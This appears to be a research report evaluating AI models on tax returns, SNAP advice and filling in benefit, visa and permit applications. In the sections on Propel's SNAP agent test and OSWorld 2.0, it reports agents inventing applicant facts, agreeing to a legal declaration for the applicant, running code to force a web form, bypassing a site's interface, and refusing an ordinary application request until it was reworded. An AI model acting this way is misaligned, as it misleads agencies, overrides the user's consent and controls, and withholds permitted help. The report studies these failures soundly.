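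Errors concentrated in one field can lower the share of returns that are entirely correct. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program to calculate tax returns for 2024. The program got 91.4% of entries right but only 35.3% of returns. Its main fault was in the line that calculates the refund, so it failed on every return with a refund due.

### Having the model write the calculator

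Han and colleagues had language models translate the tax forms and their instructions into a rules engine, a kind of translation researchers call autoformalization. A rules engine is conventional software that applies written rules and always gives the same output for the same input. The engine then calculates everyone's return, whereas the usual approach is to give a language model one taxpayer's figures and ask it for the return. Writing such software by hand is expensive. The IRS's own filing system, Direct File, cost $16 million and took more than two years.

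The method works through the forms one box at a time. A text-matching program finds the boxes, and the software sets up an empty function for each one that needs calculating. The model writes these functions in the programming language Lean, following the official instructions. The researchers run the result on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and compare every box. When a box is wrong, the model rewrites its function and the test starts again, for up to 20 rounds. The researchers then make no further changes to the program and run it on the TaxCalcBench cases, which are not used in the repairs. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines and covers 26 forms, and some boxes depend on a chain of 30 calculations.

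The table gives the share of 2025 tax-year returns in which every checked entry was exactly right. In ordinary debugging, the model sees how the program ran and then revises it, without being directed to particular boxes.

| Model | Model calculates | Model calculates, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program after ordinary debugging | Program after box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
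| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Han and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 66% and 100%, but the two figures seem to come from different sets of returns. The percentages fit 50 returns where the model did the calculations and 40 where the program did, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 51. If the 40 were among the 50 and included all 33 that GPT-6 got right, its accuracy on those 40 would be 82.5%. The program would still be more accurate, but by 17.5 percentage points instead of 34.

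Translation alone was not enough for the Claude models. Opus 5.5's program at first did worse than the model's own calculations with web search and moved ahead only after debugging, so much of the gain came from running the program on worked examples and correcting it. With the box-by-box repair that the paper proposes, GPT-5.5 reached 95%, compared with 37.5% after ordinary debugging. Ordinary debugging worked better for both Claude models.

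A perfect score on these cases doesn't prove that the program is right for everyone. The test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that depend on facts such as whether the taxpayer is widowed. The researchers also took 50 boxes from Opus 5.5's program and tried to prove that each would always give the same result as the reference program. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven contained errors by Opus. The seventh didn't match because of an error in the reference program, which gave qualifying widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions said $200,000.

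In one example, Opus's program for Virginia's state return looked for the spouse's date of birth under a label with a missing colon. It found no date, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. If people had used the program, every couple with a spouse that age would have lost the same exemption, but a single correction would have fixed the error for all of them.

Developers can also look for faults without knowing the right answer to any case. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares taxpayers who differ in only one respect. For example, a blind person should not owe more than an otherwise identical sighted person, because blind people get a larger standard deduction. Simple comparisons can miss a systematic error. A program that charges a flat 12% passes the test that tax must rise with income, but it charges a single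 person with $20,000 of taxable income $2,400 instead of the $2,168 due under the 2024 rates. The researchers therefore also checked how fast tax rose within and between tax brackets. In their tests, a team of agents built on the small model GPT-4o-mini passed 45% of the time in the worst case, compared with 9% to 15% for larger models working alone. These models are now old, but the checks would work on a program written by any model.

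### Real papers and letters from the tax authority

A rules engine still needs correct facts. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for accountants in which a model reads a client's papers and enters the figures in a tax engine. The system processed 7,000 returns at US accounting firms during one tax season. The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields correct rose from a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later. The developers, from OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings, also report "up to 97% accuracy", which is a best case, not an average.

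The accountants corrected the entries and approved every return, so these figures don't show what would happen if a taxpayer filed the system's first draft. The corrections also gave the developers a steady supply of known mistakes, which is usually unavailable for an agent working for a citizen. For example, when accountants kept filling in the number of days a property was rented out, the developers could see that the system was missing this field. The developers still had to work out which changes corrected errors and which reflected preferences or figures carried over from the previous year.

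TaxCalcBench could not detect the errors that models make when reading a taxpayer's documents. In April 2026, micro1's *Realm* tested how well three models, including GPT-5.4, prepared complete returns from wage statements, investment records and other source documents. The models passed about 50% of the checks on figures they only had to copy, 40% of those on intermediate sums and 23% of those on final values such as the refund.

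Newer models still struggle when a case has many files and the client's request is incomplete. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (27 October 2026) contains 50 assignments for tax professionals, with a median of 30 files each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the grading criteria in 10.8% of attempts. Much of this work, such as partnerships and corporate transactions, is far harder than an ordinary household's return. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that models need more training, because it sells data for training them.

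In one of its cases, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, but she could lose this relief if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra did not mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. Astra answered her question correctly, so a test that scored only that answer would have given it full marks.

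TaxLab and the original TaxCalcBench also cover only federal tax, although 42 states and the District of Columbia levy income taxes. Han and colleagues describe their TaxCalcBench cases as including state returns, which Bock and colleagues had planned to add in later editions. Many states start their calculation from a federal income figure, so an unnoticed error in that figure can make both returns wrong. Other countries need their own tests, such as *TaxPraBen* (2026) for Chinese tax practice.

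Filing a return is a separate task from calculating it. In 2025, TaxCalcBench accepted returns as plain text because models could not yet produce the file format the IRS requires. In TaxLab, the agent's work ends with a completed workbook. Neither test shows whether the IRS's computers would accept the return, or whether the agent would notice a rejection and correct the return before the deadline. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers research into US corporate tax, suggests that models that calculate well may do less well on paperwork. The best score on its calculation questions was about 88%, but no model scored above 74% on forms and filings.

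The IRS may write to a taxpayer months after accepting a return. The person whose return showed $10 of interest instead of $1,222 could well receive such a letter, since the bank reports the full amount to the IRS. An agent would have to find the misplaced penalty, explain that the tax was correct and reply before the deadline, or the taxpayer might face a bill and perhaps a fine. DAYJOB's professional assignments include disputes and IRS notices, but neither TaxLab nor TaxCalcBench tests whether an agent can handle a letter about a return it prepared itself.

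## How well do models advise people on benefits?

A test of SNAP advice has to cover state rules, unlike a test of federal tax returns, because each state chooses some of the rules that decide who qualifies. In ten states, including California, New York and Ohio, county or district offices run the programme, so even the way to rebook a missed interview can depend on the local office. The federal rules also change. A July 2025 law expanded SNAP's work requirements and restricted non-citizens' eligibility. These are among what Vals AI calls the programme's most significant policy changes since the 1990s.

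### When savings count

Under the ordinary federal rules, a household's income before deductions can be at most 130% of the poverty level. Its assets can be at most $3,000 in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. The asset limit is higher for households with an elderly or disabled member.

States can relax these limits through broad-based categorical eligibility. A state may offer low-income households a non-cash benefit funded through Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the federal cash-assistance programme, and treat those who qualify for it as eligible for SNAP. That benefit can have a higher asset limit than SNAP's ordinary rules, or none at all. Forty-six states use this option, according to *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP.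 The option can only widen access, because a household that fails the state's test can still apply under the ordinary rules.

Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* lists 13 states that still applied an asset limit in 2025. The other 37 and the District of Columbia applied none to most applicants. One test case in Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes someone who lost a job two months ago and has $10,000 in the bank but no income. This person cannot get SNAP in Texas but can in California. Nebraska also has an asset limit, but it is $25,000, so the savings would not disqualify them there either. A model that applies the federal limit everywhere will be wrong in most of the country.

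A correct answer can also go out of date. On 10 November 2026, USDA proposed restricting this automatic eligibility to households that receive TANF assistance, and estimated that 6.3 million people would lose benefits in 2029, according to The Dispute Index's *USDA rule to end SNAP broad-based categorical eligibility* (2026). Kim's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026) reports that President Trump has sought to restrict the policy since his first term. USDA calls the policy a loophole, while CBPP, a think tank that opposes the change, argues in *SNAP’s “Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility” Supports Working Families* that it supports low-paid workers and encourages saving.

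Paluzzi (2026) explains in *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP* that the proposal, published in the Federal Register, has no effect unless USDA issues a final rule, and that the public can comment until 10 December. A final rule would bring the federal limit back for many households, and a model that now correctly ignores a Californian's savings would then give wrong advice. For now, a model that treats the proposal as law would discourage that person from claiming.

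### A simulated claimant and an expert checklist

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, developed Public Benefits Bench with the Center for Civic Futures, which supported the work, and Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit. The benchmark's 459 scenarios cover all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background facts that emerge only in conversation, such as the size of the bonus. SNAP policy experts validated each scenario's rubric, a checklist of what a reliable answer should contain. The rubrics average between six and seven criteria.

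In the conversations, GPT-5.5 plays the claimant. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the answers against the rubric. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets across 230 of the scenarios. Vals AI keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, according to its *About Vals*.

Vals AI tested each model with and without web search, and with and without a conversation. It published the study in June 2026 and later revised the benchmark, which changed the average scores considerably.

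| Condition | First version (13 models) | Revised version (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Web search only | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation only | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Both | 56.3% | 58.4% |

In both versions, models did best on average with both conversation and web search, but it is less clear which aid matters more. In the first version by Vals AI, each alone raised the average score by about 7 percentage points. In the revised version, conversation alone raised it by 24.5 points and web search alone by 4.5. The thirteenth model doesn't explain the difference, because the other twelve averaged 41% with neither aid in the first version and 28% in the revised one.

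Search did not help every model. In the revised version, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored lower with search than without it. Propel notes that websites contradict one another on asset limits, so a model that searches may find the wrong page.

Vals AI attributes the gain from conversation to models asking questions. A sample conversation it published suggests another explanation. The simulated claimant asks how long SNAP money stays on a payment card after someone in Missouri loses eligibility, and the model replies at length without asking anything. The claimant then sends five sets of follow-up questions, including which of two federal options Missouri uses and how the state would send notice. The claimant's instructions already contained points that a good answer should make, such as the time limit and the notice period. If other scenarios work the same way, part of the gain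 arises because the simulated claimant, unlike the mother who did not mention her childcare costs, knows what to ask.

The use of Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge adds further uncertainty. In a check of 124 criteria, it agreed with SNAP experts 80.6% of the time. It marked 15 criteria as failed that the experts had passed, and seven as passed that they had failed, so the published scores may be several points too low. Three other candidate judges, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, agreed with the experts almost as often. A Claude judge might still favour answers from Claude models. Vals AI could check for this by having one of the other judges regrade the answers.

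On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score with both aids, at 76.93%. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 74.90%, and Meta's Wonder Full with 73.75%. Opus 5 was still first in late November on Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector*.

A score of 77% does not mean that Opus 5 gives 77% of people a correct answer, although Vals AI described the best score in its first version, 71.7%, in that way. The share of answers that meet every criterion can be much lower, just as a model can get most form fields right but few whole forms. If each question had six criteria and failures were independent, only 21% of answers would meet them all. However, an answer can still be right without meeting every criterion, because some criteria cover useful extras, such as a warning that thieves target cards with large balances.

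A model that calculates tax and benefit amounts accurately doesn't necessarily give good advice. GPT-6 Sol had the highest score on PolicyEngine's test of these calculations, at 95.0%, but met only 56.63% of the criteria here and ranked about 40th of 50 models.

### Where the advice goes wrong

The SNAP experts who worked on the benchmark found that models tended to fail when the answer depended on local procedures that agencies do not publish, when the rules had changed recently, or when several rules interacted.

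The Missouri conversation involved an unpublished procedure. Federal rules let a state remove unused benefits either after 274 days without account activity or 274 days after it issued them. The model could not find out which option Missouri had chosen, because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It explained this and advised spending each deposit within about nine months, which is safe under both options. The model met only three of the five criteria, but a claimant who followed its advice would not have lost any benefits.

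The overall scores do not clearly reflect local variation. The median was 57.9% for states where counties or districts run SNAP and 59.9% for the others. Vals AI suggests that the county-run states are often large, so the models may have seen more about them during training. A national average could also hide problems in small states, because California and New York account for a disproportionate share of the questions and many states have only a few.

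Models averaged 59.6% on work requirements but 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status, although the same law had recently changed both. Vals AI suspects that the work requirements attracted more public discussion and that newer models learned from it.

In the mother's case, the interacting rules concern household composition, income and deductions. Models averaged 55.1% on household composition, 54.8% on income and 59.1% on deductions. She must also report changes. That stage of the process had the most questions, 70, and models averaged 56.0% on them.

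Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* found similar weaknesses using 30 expert-validated questions. The models did well on basic income limits but struggled with recent changes, households subject to several special rules, and differences between states. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged about 40% without access to policy documents. The models tested were small and are now old, so the score is less useful than the shared finding about what is difficult.

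Vals AI also ranks 23 topics by difficulty, but many have too few questions for a meaningful ranking. The highest average, 86.1% for certification periods, comes from two questions, and the lowest, 41.2% for denials, comes from three. In the first version, the average for certification periods was 66.7%, also from two questions. Among the four topics with at least 20 questions, the averages range only from 54.8% to 60.3%. The evidence therefore doesn't support Vals AI's claim that a question's topic predicts its difficulty far better than the stage of the process does. The low average for overpayments and fraud, 41.5%, comes from six questions, too few to establish how well models advise someone who faces a debt.

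### Letting a program decide what to ask

An agent that has to remember several rules during a conversation may forget to ask about one of them. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles et al., February 2025) introduced BeNYfits, a benchmark of eligibility interviews, and ProADA, a method meant to prevent this.

A language model, GPT-4o in the original work, first reads a benefit's eligibility rules and writes them as a short Python program. The software runs this program without any information about the household, and the program stops at the first missing fact it needs, such as whether there is a child in the home. A second language model asks the user for that fact and converts the reply into a value the program can use. The software then reruns the program, repeating these steps until it reaches a decision.

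To apply the savings rule, a program of this kind could first ask which state the claimant lives in. It would then ask a Texan about savings, but could skip the question for most Californians. If the program also calculated the mother's benefit, it would ask about childcare costs because it has to subtract them, even if she had never mentioned a neighbour. It would ask whether she and her brother buy and prepare food together only if the model had included that rule when it wrote the program.

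Toles and colleagues tested the method on 82 benefits and services in New York City, using simulated households of up to six people. They scored it with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of "eligible" verdicts that are right) and R is recall (the share of eligible cases that the agent finds).

Averaged over two sets of households, ProADA scored 55.6 out of 100, the best conventional agent scored 42.2 and random guessing scored 36.3. GPT-4o without the program scored 35.7 when it reasoned before each step, slightly worse than guessing. ProADA asked 16.5 questions per household, compared with 15.8 for GPT-4o, so the improvement did not come from asking many more questions.

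ProADA's verdicts were still poor. With households that resembled the city's population, it missed a third of the benefits for which people qualified (recall 66.7%), and 44% of its "eligible" verdicts were wrong (precision 55.8%). One of the researchers played the agent on 39 cases from the other set and got 89.7% right.

The models are long out of date, but the conventional agents' failures show what the program contributed. These agents often asked only about the user and ignored the rest of the family, or decided before they had all the facts. With ProADA, a mistake in the program affected every later conversation, and the method could not continue after an unexpected answer such as "I don't know". The researchers also worked from plain-English summaries of the rules and edited out vague phrases such as "may be eligible". Real benefit rules are less tidy, and someone would have to update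 the program whenever they changed.

### Should people stop asking chatbots?

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet reliable on SNAP, and recommends that states steer residents to trusted sources instead. In the longer term, it wants states to publish more of their procedures and build narrow chatbots that draw on internal manuals.

Propel is more optimistic. In August and September 2025, it asked 44 models, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" GPT-3.5 answered that the savings might make the person ineligible, which could have discouraged eligible people from applying. Models released by mid-2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned that some states had dropped the limit on savings. The best of the later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, named the 13 states that still had a limit, and some added that $10,000 would be allowed in Nebraska.

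This is good evidence of progress on one question, but weaker evidence about SNAP advice in general. Propel also used Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, to help analyse the answers. Results on Propel's earlier set of 25 questions were more mixed, with scores from 48% for GPT-4o Mini to 80% for two Gemini models. On the Texas version of the savings question, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash passed. Two small OpenAI models also passed, but every OpenAI model either failed the California version or refused to answer it. Testers need both versions because a model that always answered "no" would pass the Texas one.

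Vals AI's own results also show progress. In the revised version, the best score with both aids rose from 68.1% in the June study to 76.93% in October. But a newer model can give worse advice than its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol scored almost ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Opus 5.

Both organisations have a stake in the debate. Propel builds technology that uses AI to help people navigate benefits. Vals AI offers evaluations to governments, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Investing in Vals*). Vals AI's partner, Code for America (2026), announced in May that it is developing Claude-based tools for SNAP caseworkers with Anthropic, and Claude models lead the benchmark. The recommendation to build specialised chatbots also suits organisations that fund or build such tools. These interests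 don't show that the results are wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check the results because the test questions are private.

Vals AI measures models against an expert's idea of a good answer, but many claimants cannot get such an answer from anyone. Vals AI says waits on state phone lines routinely exceed an hour, and someone calling on a work break may have to hang up. Official decisions also contain mistakes. USDA says almost 11% of SNAP payments contain errors, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026). That figure measures errors in payments, not advice, so it cannot be compared with a chatbot's 77%. Human helpers also give wrong answers, and *SNAP scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, provides questions from a study of how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of human helpers.

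Suppose 100 people have a question and 60 wait long enough to reach the state, which answers them all correctly. If all 100 instead asked a chatbot that answered 80 correctly, 20 more people would have the right answer, but 20 would have a wrong one. Whether the chatbot is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. These numbers are invented, and neither Vals AI nor Propel has measured the real ones.

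A wrong answer to the question about savings may do little extra harm. Someone wrongly told that $10,000 in savings disqualifies them is in much the same position as someone who gave up on the phone line and never applied. If they are wrongly told they qualify, they lose the time it takes to apply. A chatbot that says "it depends on your state, so apply and let the agency decide" could help many people even if it gets some details wrong.

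Asking a chatbot about reporting a change is riskier. If the mother's hours go back up and a chatbot wrongly tells her that she need not report it, she may build up a debt. Without the chatbot's answer, she might have reported the change to be safe. Propel's earlier test included a similar case in California. The claimant could wait until the next scheduled report, and only one of the seven models got this right. A good average score on general SNAP questions would not justify relying on a chatbot for advice about reporting changes.

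The best advice is also slow and can be expensive. On the October leaderboard, Opus 5 worked for about 30 minutes per question, at a cost of $3.95. Vals AI calls even 13 minutes impractical, though waiting half an hour is better than spending an hour on hold if the claimant can do something else in the meantime. A cheaper model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, scored 68.94% for eight cents a question but took 37 minutes. Someone who gets a reply from a free chatbot within seconds is probably not getting the kind of answer that earned these scores.

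## What happens when an agent fills in a real application form?

On a real benefits website, an agent must handle menus, time limits, requests for sensitive data and a legal declaration, none of which came up in the tests of tax calculation and SNAP advice. On 27 April 2026, Propel published *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, a test of two consumer agents on live SNAP websites. Propel calls the test exploratory, not a reproducible evaluation. It shows what kinds of mistakes agents make, but not how often.

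### Two agents and one invented applicant

Propel's testers tried OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, using new accounts with memory switched off. They worded their requests as an ordinary person might, beginning with "Apply for food stamps for me." ChatGPT started at once and paused when the site offered a sign-in. Claude refused, but it helped fill in the form after the testers changed the wording slightly.

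The testers then described an invented applicant, Jane Smith, born on 1 January 2000. She was single, lived alone, had no job or income, kept $5,000 in a bank account and paid $1,000 a month in rent from her savings. They also supplied an address, an email address and a phone number, and told the agents not to submit the form.

Both agents found the official websites in California and Florida and chose the right programme, although neither site uses the phrase "food stamps". They also worked out Jane's missing zip code. ChatGPT checked her unit number with the testers. When the testers asked Claude to pause, it warned them that the site would time out after 15 minutes.

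Jane's phone number had a typo that gave it eleven digits. ChatGPT entered the first ten without noticing the typo. Claude noticed the extra digit but also entered the first ten. Neither agent asked for the correct number, so the agency would probably not reach Jane if it phoned to interview her.

When the form asked for something Jane had not mentioned, both agents usually guessed. ChatGPT wrote that she had no Social Security number and would provide it later. Claude wrote that she had applied for one but not yet received it. Neither statement had any basis. Propel suggests that the agents were trying to finish the job while avoiding handling sensitive data.

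Both agents also chose paperless communication for Jane. ChatGPT chose it because it was "eco-friendly", and Claude because it took "paperless" to mean email alerts. This choice can have serious consequences, as it did for Teddy Broe in Michigan. Finally, both agents ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read the Statement of Understanding, which sets out the legal terms.

Neither agent completed the form within an hour without help. ChatGPT was slow and got stuck in loops after clicking in the wrong places. Claude could not select Florida from a menu of states, so it tried to force the selection by running its own code in the page. The page froze, and the testers had to start again. The testers gave each agent a screenshot of a bank statement. ChatGPT uploaded it without comparing it with the form. Claude failed to upload it but pointed out that the balance differed from the one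 in the application.

A test of two products with one applicant cannot give an error rate, and agents built on newer models may ask more questions. But Jane's case was about as simple as a SNAP application can be, since she had no children, wages or childcare costs, and no brother staying with her.

### Five kinds of failure

The mistakes in Propel's test fall into five groups, and testers need different evidence to detect each of them.

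| Failure | Example from Propel's test | How a tester could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the page | Claude took "paperless" to mean email alerts | Compare the agent's explanation with the wording on the page |
| Entering a wrong value | ChatGPT shortened the phone number without noticing | Compare the entry with the reference answer |
| Inventing a fact | Both agents made untrue statements about the Social Security number | Look for a source for each entry in what the applicant said or supplied |
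| Failing to ask | Claude noticed the extra digit but did not query it | Check whether the agent raised the problem with the applicant |
| Agreeing for the applicant | Both agents ticked the box for the Statement of Understanding | Check who ticked the box, and whether the applicant had seen the terms |

One mistake can belong to two groups. Claude's handling of the phone number, for example, was both a wrong entry and a failure to ask. Making agents better at using web pages could reduce misreadings, but it would not stop an agent from guessing when it could have asked.

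A completion score measures whether an agent reached the end of a form, or how many of the required fields it filled in. It misses the last three kinds of failure and can reward them. An agent gets the same credit for an invented fact as for a true one, and no credit for asking the applicant a question, which also takes time. If the site requires the declaration, an agent that leaves it for the applicant cannot reach the end alone, so it scores lower than an agent that ticks the box.

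Comparing the entries with reference answers catches only some invented facts, because many guesses are right. Suppose a form has ten yes-or-no questions about unusual circumstances, such as a disability, and 95% of applicants would answer "no" to each. An agent that enters "no" every time without asking gets 95% of these entries right. If the answers are independent, it gets all ten right for about 60% of applicants (0.95¹⁰). All its errors affect people with unusual circumstances, which may qualify them for extra help.

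A test that counts completed fields would also score a short SNAP application as a failure, even though sending one may be sensible. A SNAP application is legally valid with only a name, an address and a signature. These are not enough for a decision, but submitting them sets the filing date and starts the agency's 30-day deadline. Both agents followed the websites' advice to keep filling in the form. An applicant in a hurry might do better to send the short version at once and give the remaining facts to a caseworker than to send a long form full of guesses.

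An agent can get full marks on a test after bypassing the website's controls. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, many of them on copies of real websites. In one task, a user asked the agent to select a hotel suite and said she would enter her personal details herself. A moving pop-up obstructed GPT-5.5, so it read the site's code, sent a request directly to the server to open the checkout page, and received full marks. The agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for instance by force-quitting a program. On a benefits website, a shortcut like GPT-5.5's could skip a warning that the applicant needs to read.

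*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a family of computer-use agents trained on recorded attempts at tasks. The developers use a recording only if it passes separate checks for correctness, efficiency and "critical-point adherence", which means stopping where the agent needs the user's information or consent. Both of Propel's agents would fail a similar check at the declaration on a SNAP form, however accurate their other entries were.

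A trained person can also check the form before it goes in, as caseworkers do with Nava's form-filling assistant, but someone like Jane, using a consumer agent at home, would have to do this herself. Propel discusses how users can keep control of their cases in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*

### Paper forms

A web page's code usually marks where each answer goes, but a scanned form has only lines, boxes and blank space. FormGym tests whether agents can put the right answer in the right place on such a form. Its 215 test pages contain 3,889 fields and include old scanned documents, Australian financial filings, forms in seven languages other than English, and ten car loan applications. None of these sets focuses on benefits or permits.

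The agent receives an image of a blank form and a person's details. For the car loan forms, the applicants are four invented people, and the agent may have to combine several details, such as a street, a city and a postcode. It then specifies what to write and the coordinates for the text. An entry counts as correct if the value is right and the centre of the text falls inside the right field.

Toles and colleagues also built FieldFinder, a small model that finds a field when the agent names it. The table shows the percentage of fields that agents filled in correctly. For the car loans, the agents received the applicant's details as text, and all except Claude Computer Use had to place all their answers in one go.

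| Agent | Average across all form sets | Car-loan forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Computer Use, with an image editor | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude 4 with FieldFinder | 23.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4, given the position of every field | 75.3% | 74.0% |

The last two rows show that finding the right place was the main obstacle. Claude 4 often produced the right answer, but without help it put most of its answers exactly halfway across the page. The car-loan forms were especially difficult because they averaged 89 fields a page, so a misplaced answer could easily land in another field, leaving the correct field empty and spoiling the other.

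When Claude 4 had the positions of the fields and up to five rounds to correct its work, its score on the car-loan forms rose to 90%. The score fell to 56% when many of the applicant's details came from an image of another completed form, which is closer to what happens when a claimant hands over a payslip or last year's application. Without the positions, the models usually stopped after the first round, and in some car-loan tests they attempted fewer than half the fields.

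The limit of five minutes a page put Claude Computer Use at a particular disadvantage because it needed about 28 minutes for every 100 fields. At that speed, a car-loan page would have taken about 25 minutes, so the agent's 2.7% result partly reflects the time limit.

Toles and colleagues published FormGym at a conference in March 2026, but they tested models from 2025, and current ones may find the boxes much more easily. The test also excludes PDFs with interactive fields, which many public bodies provide. For electronic forms, the scores with known box positions are therefore a better guide than the 23%, though they are also dated. Toles and colleagues recommend that a qualified person proofread every form and that agents only suggest where a signature should go, because the legal status of such signatures varies between countries.

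### Visa and residence permit applications

The best evidence on visa forms comes from OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent asks for help when an application has a problem. In one task, a student needs a DS-2019, a document required for a US exchange visitor visa. The student's papers are on the computer, and the agent has to complete nine questionnaires on a simulated portal. The programme costs $18,000, but the student's bank certificate shows only $12,000. The portal warns that it will reject applications with insufficient funds.

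Claude Opus 4.7 completed the questionnaires, then stopped before signing the statement of understanding and asked for a new certificate. When the simulated user supplied one, Opus noticed that the file was in a hidden folder under a random name and that several details matched the old certificate. It asked the user about this before continuing. The way the test delivered the file may have caused these oddities, but a careful human helper would have asked about them too. Opus still lost marks because of a fault in the scoring program. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking for the missing evidence.

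Opus's success on this task was not typical. Six tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require the agent to notice a problem and contact the user. Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed only one of the six. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports a general finding that agents guess when they should ask. Across all 108 tasks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% but earned 54.8% of the available marks on average.

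The wording of the request may help explain why Opus asked the student for better evidence while Claude Cowork guessed at Jane's details. The student asked the agent to review everything carefully and make sure there were no problems before submitting, but Jane's request didn't include this. The student's test also gave the agent a specific command for contacting the user. Testers could run the same form with both wordings to find out how much the wording matters. If it matters a lot, people who don't know to ask for a careful review will get worse applications.

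*Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tests an earlier step, choosing the right permit. The task is designed for human resources staff. For each of 52 invented foreign workers, models had to give the permit category and the specific legal label within it, and decide whether the application was a renewal and whether the person needed a visa. The rules depend on nationality. Algerians, for example, come under a separate agreement between France and Algeria.

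The larger of two small models, Qwen3.5-27B, chose the right category for 50% of the workers from memory. This rose to 75% when the software gave it relevant passages from the law and official guidance. But it got all four parts right for only 18 of the 52 workers (34.6%). It did worst on visas, where it usually erred by leaving out one that the worker needed. The instructions had not emphasised the visa question, so a better prompt might help.

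For those 18 workers, the model's lists of supporting documents scored only 45.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. A person with the right permit category could still arrive without an essential document. Abtout and colleagues used the same model to draft answers for human annotators to correct, which may have favoured it. Larger models might do better. The test covers only recommendations, so it cannot show whether an agent would fill in the application correctly.

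*ImmigrationQA* (2026) reports that general-purpose models routinely confuse similar US immigration form numbers and misstate deadlines. It too tests answers to questions. Choosing the wrong form is particularly serious for an agent because it can then fill in every field accurately and still produce a useless application.

### Building and planning permits

No published test appears to have scored an agent on preparing a member of the public's application for a building permit, planning permission, a business licence or residence registration. Jordan and colleagues point out that general web benchmarks do not target government portals. *Back to Basics* (2026) includes an invented portal where users can apply for permits, register vehicles and file taxes, but the seven tasks on that portal are for training agents.

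The nearest evidence comes from tools that check applications. From March to October 2025, Seattle ran real construction projects through an AI tool called CivCheck, and city staff reviewed the same applications. The tool was 87% accurate at checking whether applications were complete and 92% accurate at checking whether designs complied with the rules, according to the City of Seattle (2026). In its evaluation report, the city recommended a further pilot focused on completeness, where it expected the greater benefit. Both accuracy figures combine missed problems, which can delay a project later, with false alarms, which make applicants correct something that was already right.

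The City of Toronto's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check* gives applicants a similar check before they apply. It is voluntary, covers eligible residential projects and does not submit anything. City staff still carry out the full review. The tool can help applicants notice that a document is missing, but they or their architect have to prepare it.

Permits are harder for agents partly because much of the information is in drawings. For a house extension, the distance from the new wall to the boundary must be the same on the site plan, the floor plan and the form. In a related engineering task in OSWorld 2.0, an agent had to make a computer model of a metal bracket from a technical drawing. The result looked plausible, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the agent earned 35% of the marks. A planning applicant might not notice a similar mistake until a reviewer rejected the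 plans or a builder used them.

Several agencies or departments may also have to approve the same project. If the fire department asks for a wider exit, the new drawing may break a rule that the planning department already checked. A realistic test would need simulated reviewers who send back corrections, and a check that the agent updated every affected document. A SNAP application can involve several rounds too, but one office usually decides it.

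Permit applications are harder to score because officers use discretion. In England, the government has tested an AI prototype with Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils. According to Eichler's *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026), it gives planning officers an initial assessment of householder applications and is meant to cut the average time from eight weeks to four. The officer still makes the final decision, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Officers may have to judge whether an extension would take too much light from a neighbour, and two competent officers can disagree. Testers therefore cannot treat one officer's approval as proof that the agent prepared the application well.

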